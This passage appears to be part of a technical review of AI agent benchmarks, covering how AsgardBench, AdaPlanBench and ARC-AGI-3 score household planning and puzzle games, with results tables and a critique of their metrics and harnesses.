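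An episode ends when the agent meets all the goals, which in a kitchen include turning off the tap and closing the fridge. It also ends after ten impossible actions in a row, after more than eight repeats of the same action or sequence, or when the agent runs out of steps. The step limit is based on how many steps a program takes when it can see the whole scene from the start. An agent that is still making progress can use up to twice that many, and the limit is never below 20, which leaves room for some wrong guesses.

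### What the pictures and the error messages are worth

The table shows success rates in per cent. Tupini and colleagues ran most models several times and took the median. "Result" means the agent learned only whether each action worked, and "reason" means it also learned why an action failed. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Model | Images, no feedback | Images, result | Images, reason | No images, no feedback | No images, result | No images, reason |
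|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 71.3 | – | – | 25.0 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.9 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 23.1 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 23.4 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
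| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.2 | 5.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

In the standard setting, agents receive images and the results of their actions. Removing the images cut the score by more than half for every model except the two weakest, which did no better with images than without. With neither images nor results, Kimi-K2.5 still solved about 14% of the tasks. Those tasks evidently need no replanning, because the agent could not have learned anything while acting. The test set includes a few tasks with no hidden variation, such as turning on the television.

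Error messages could partly replace images. Without images, Kimi-K2.5's score nearly doubled, from 21.9% to 41.4%, when the messages explained each failure. Qwen3-VL scored higher with explanations and no images (38.3%) than with images and no explanations (32.4%). When Kimi-K2.5 had images, its score was 2.4 points lower with explanations than without, a difference well within the range of chance for 108 tasks, although Tupini and colleagues write that detailed feedback helped every model.

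These results support the paper's main criticism of older household benchmarks, that agents without vision do well on them. The paper cites ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench, and attributes the problem to familiar routines and error messages that explain too much. The point about routines fits ALFWorld, but the point about error messages doesn't, because its only error message is "Nothing happens". ALFWorld also lets agents do without vision by describing in words everything they would otherwise have to see.

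AsgardBench has the opposite difficulty, because an agent can fail by misreading a picture. GPT-4o mistook reflections on a pan for flames, and GPT-5.2 wrongly inferred that it was holding part of a stool. The simulator shows held objects floating, so the harness draws a translucent hand over the picture. Removing the hand cut GLM-4.6V's score from 30.6% to 15.7%, although the planning problem was the same. Tupini and colleagues did not run the agents with an accurate written description of each scene. Comparing text with images, as Plancraft does, would have shown how many failures came from poor vision and how many from poor replanning.

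How the runs ended gives some evidence of poor replanning. Weaker models often got stuck in a loop or tried one impossible action after another, even though the list they were shown marked each attempt as a failure. Stronger models usually ran out of steps instead. Badly formatted answers, which had produced zero scores in ALFWorld, were almost absent.

The agents could also write themselves short reminders for the next turn, for example that a plate was dirty. Without these reminders, Kimi-K2.5's score fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, but GPT-4o's rose from 23.4% to 29.9%. The weaker models did better without reminders, possibly because reminders based on misread pictures misled them.

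### Limits that appear when a plan breaks them

AdaPlanBench, by Liu and colleagues, uses only text and has no simulator. The agent proposes a plan for one of 307 household tasks, and language-model judges compare it with a hidden list of constraints. If the plan breaks any, a simulated user tells the agent which ones, and the agent tries again. The agent always learns why its plan failed, so the difficulty lies in finding another plan and remembering everything the user has said.

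To build the lists, Liu and colleagues had three language models propose plans for each task. They then added constraints against the tools in those plans, either making a tool unavailable or having the user dislike one of its properties. They asked for new plans that respected these constraints and repeated the process. The constraints therefore rule out the solutions that language models tend to suggest first. In the main test, tasks average about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints. Each task has a known solution, and Liu and colleagues dropped any constraint that would have ruled it out.

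Take the wrinkled suit again, with no iron in the house and an owner who worries about high heat. An episode might go like this:

1. The agent suggests ironing the suit. This breaks both constraints, but the simulated user reveals only one kind at a time, starting with world constraints. The agent learns that there is no iron.
2. The agent suggests a garment steamer, which also produces high heat. The agent had not yet heard about this worry, so the violation doesn't count as a repeat. The user now mentions it.
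3. The agent suggests hanging the suit up, misting it with water and smoothing it by hand. If this breaks none of the other hidden constraints, the episode ends.

If the agent had suggested a hot hair dryer in the third turn, it would have repeated a violation it knew about. An episode stops early if the agent goes two turns in a row without breaking a new constraint or producing a valid plan, since it is then only repeating old mistakes. Episodes are also limited to 20 turns, but the average episode took between four and seven, and only one of GPT-5's tasks reached the limit.

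In AdaPlanBench, a bad proposal has almost no consequences for the agent because nobody carries it out, so the agent can suggest an iron just to find out whether there is one. In AsgardBench, a wrong step uses up part of a limited supply and may leave a mess to clear up.

### Valid plans that the judges reject

AdaPlanBench calls full-plan accuracy the valid plan rate. Its headline figure, "accuracy", also requires an average score of at least 4 on every quality that three language models rate from 1 to 5, such as physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

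accuracy = tasks whose final plan breaks no constraint and passes the quality check ÷ all tasks

The table shows the results in per cent, except for the last column, which counts how often a model broke constraints the user had already disclosed. Liu and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would have been with a pass mark of 3.

| Model | Full-plan accuracy | Accuracy, pass mark 4 | Accuracy, pass mark 3 | Repeated violations per task |
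|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.8 | 84.7 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3 | 61.9 | 77.2 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2 | 43.3 | 69.1 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.8 | 42.4 | 54.4 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0 | 35.5 | 57.0 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2 | 34.5 | 68.7 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 0.86 |

GPT-5's accuracy was 67.75%, almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34.53%. Both models ended about 90% of tasks with a plan that satisfied every constraint, Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly more often. The whole gap comes from the quality check, which about three-quarters of GPT-5's valid plans passed, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

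Lowering the pass mark to 3 shrinks GPT-5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 33 points to 16. For effectiveness, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans averaged 4.06, barely above the standard pass mark, while GPT-5's averaged 4.57. The two models differed most on whether a plan anticipated damage to the home (3.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.76 for GPT-5). Anticipating damage is useful in a household plan, but it has little to do with adapting to a constraint the user has just mentioned.

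Some check on quality is still needed, because the constraints are all prohibitions. A plan to leave the suit as it is would satisfy every one of them, much as the agent that did nothing passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks. Qwen3-8B ended 82% of tasks with a valid plan, but its plans averaged only 2.96 for effectiveness, so many of them probably would not have worked.

Accuracy in AdaPlanBench therefore measures whether an agent can find a good plan among those the constraints still allow. It measures constraint handling poorly, because a model can score low without breaking any constraints. Full-plan accuracy measures constraint handling better, provided that the plans are real attempts at the task.

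Both figures depend on language-model judges. Liu and colleagues compared the constraint judges with people on 166 turns, and in about 90% of them the two agreed exactly on which constraints the plan broke. Most disagreements involved a single constraint, but if a judge misses a plan's only violation, the episode ends and the agent gets credit for a valid plan.

### Constraints that the agent has already heard

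The ten models in the study averaged 0.3 repeated violations of world constraints and 0.5 of user constraints per task. About 18% of tasks ended without a valid plan, nearly always because the agent kept breaking known constraints.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated violations about equally often, but GPT-5 repeated fewer in proportion to the number of constraints it had discovered. It broke more new constraints per turn and took more turns, so by a rough calculation it had discovered about 28 constraints by the end of an average task, compared with 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

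Liu and colleagues interpret the high number of constraints that GPT-5 triggered as a sign of active exploration. Across the ten models, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9 with the number of new constraints triggered per turn, for both kinds. A simpler possible explanation is that a detailed plan that uses many tools will run into more prohibitions, and judges may also rate it as more effective. With only ten models, three of them from the GPT-5 family, the correlation isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

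To test how much forgetting hurts performance, Liu and colleagues gave four models a complete list of the disclosed constraints at every turn. The list only made information already scattered through the conversation easier to use. Full-plan accuracy typically rose by 5 to 15 points, which is good evidence that the models had been losing track of constraints. Accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. With the list, the models broke fewer constraints, but many of the additional valid plans evidently failed the quality check.

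A second experiment started from plans that satisfied every constraint but failed the quality check. The model was told which qualities the plan lacked and had up to six more turns to improve it. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but full-plan accuracy fell by about 20 points for the two proprietary models and about 40 for the two open ones. While making their plans more effective, the models often reintroduced something the user had ruled out. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models give too much weight to the latest complaint. It is also possible that so few good solutions remain after some 40 prohibitions that almost any improvement breaks one.

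Agents had more trouble with user constraints than with world constraints when Liu and colleagues tested each kind separately. The world constraint "There is no iron" rules out one tool, while a user's worry about high heat also rules out the steamer, the hair dryer and the tumble dryer, which the agent has to work out for itself. An agent may therefore repeat a violation because it doesn't recognize that a constraint applies to a tool, even when it remembers the constraint.

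### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, goes further by leaving out the rules as well. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games, each with several levels. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that human and AI players are told which actions are available but get no instructions. They have to find out what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win.

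ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. It claims that humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two people finished each one. However, on the 25 games for which it has published the data, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula:

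level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions by the AI)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 0.25, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, since level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes twice as many actions on the fifth. Its score for the game is

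(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 75%

An agent that never finishes the fifth level can't score more than 67% on that game, however well it plays the other levels. The total score is the average over all the games.

Only actions that affect the game count toward the score. An agent can consider a hundred moves in its reasoning without penalty, but trying them all in the game would ruin its score. This scoring rewards planning over trial and error much more strongly than the scoring in ALFWorld or AsgardBench, where the agent only has to stay within a step limit.

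The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, with a maximum level score of 1. ARC Prize switched to the median player because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the best result impossible. It also raised the maximum so that one poor level would not spoil the score of an otherwise excellent game. The two changes added only about half a point to scores.

### From below 1% to 100%

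The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). How much of that rise came from the models is disputed because the harness also changed.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. Between turns, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this held the company's models back. The two settings preserve the model's reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Eight of the 11 people who tried that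 game had finished it.

ARC Prize then added a second test condition, the Provider Adapter harness, which uses such features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, compares the two conditions on games that ARC Prize keeps private.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
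| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the difference between the harnesses is far larger. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra did better at its lowest setting than at any setting with the Standard harness, and the runs also cost less.

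*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) states the critics' case in its title. GPT-6 Astra would not have scored 99.9% with the Standard harness. But the Provider Adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as human players do without effort. It doesn't choose moves or explain the games, and ARC Prize does not let models run code by default. On this view, the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, while the Standard harness also tests how well a model takes notes.

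ARC Prize still reports both scores. It argues that the Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, and that a truly general AI should manage with it. Another, more practical reason is that outsiders can read a model's notes but not the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries forward, so with that system they can't check what the model had learned about a game before it made a move.

Other harnesses do give the model new abilities. In PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added the rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. The team behind Strands Agents, a software toolkit, reports a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 in a harness that lets the model search a log of the game and run scripts. These results measure the model and its software together, as did the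 TravelPlanner scores that depended on a solver.

Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100% with the Provider Adapter. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, with a score of 72.56%.

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether an agent failed to explore, misunderstood the rules, missed the goal or planned badly. The efficiency figures are more informative. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even on the games they could solve. The main obstacle for these models seems to have been working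 out the rules and remembering them, more than planning with rules they already knew.
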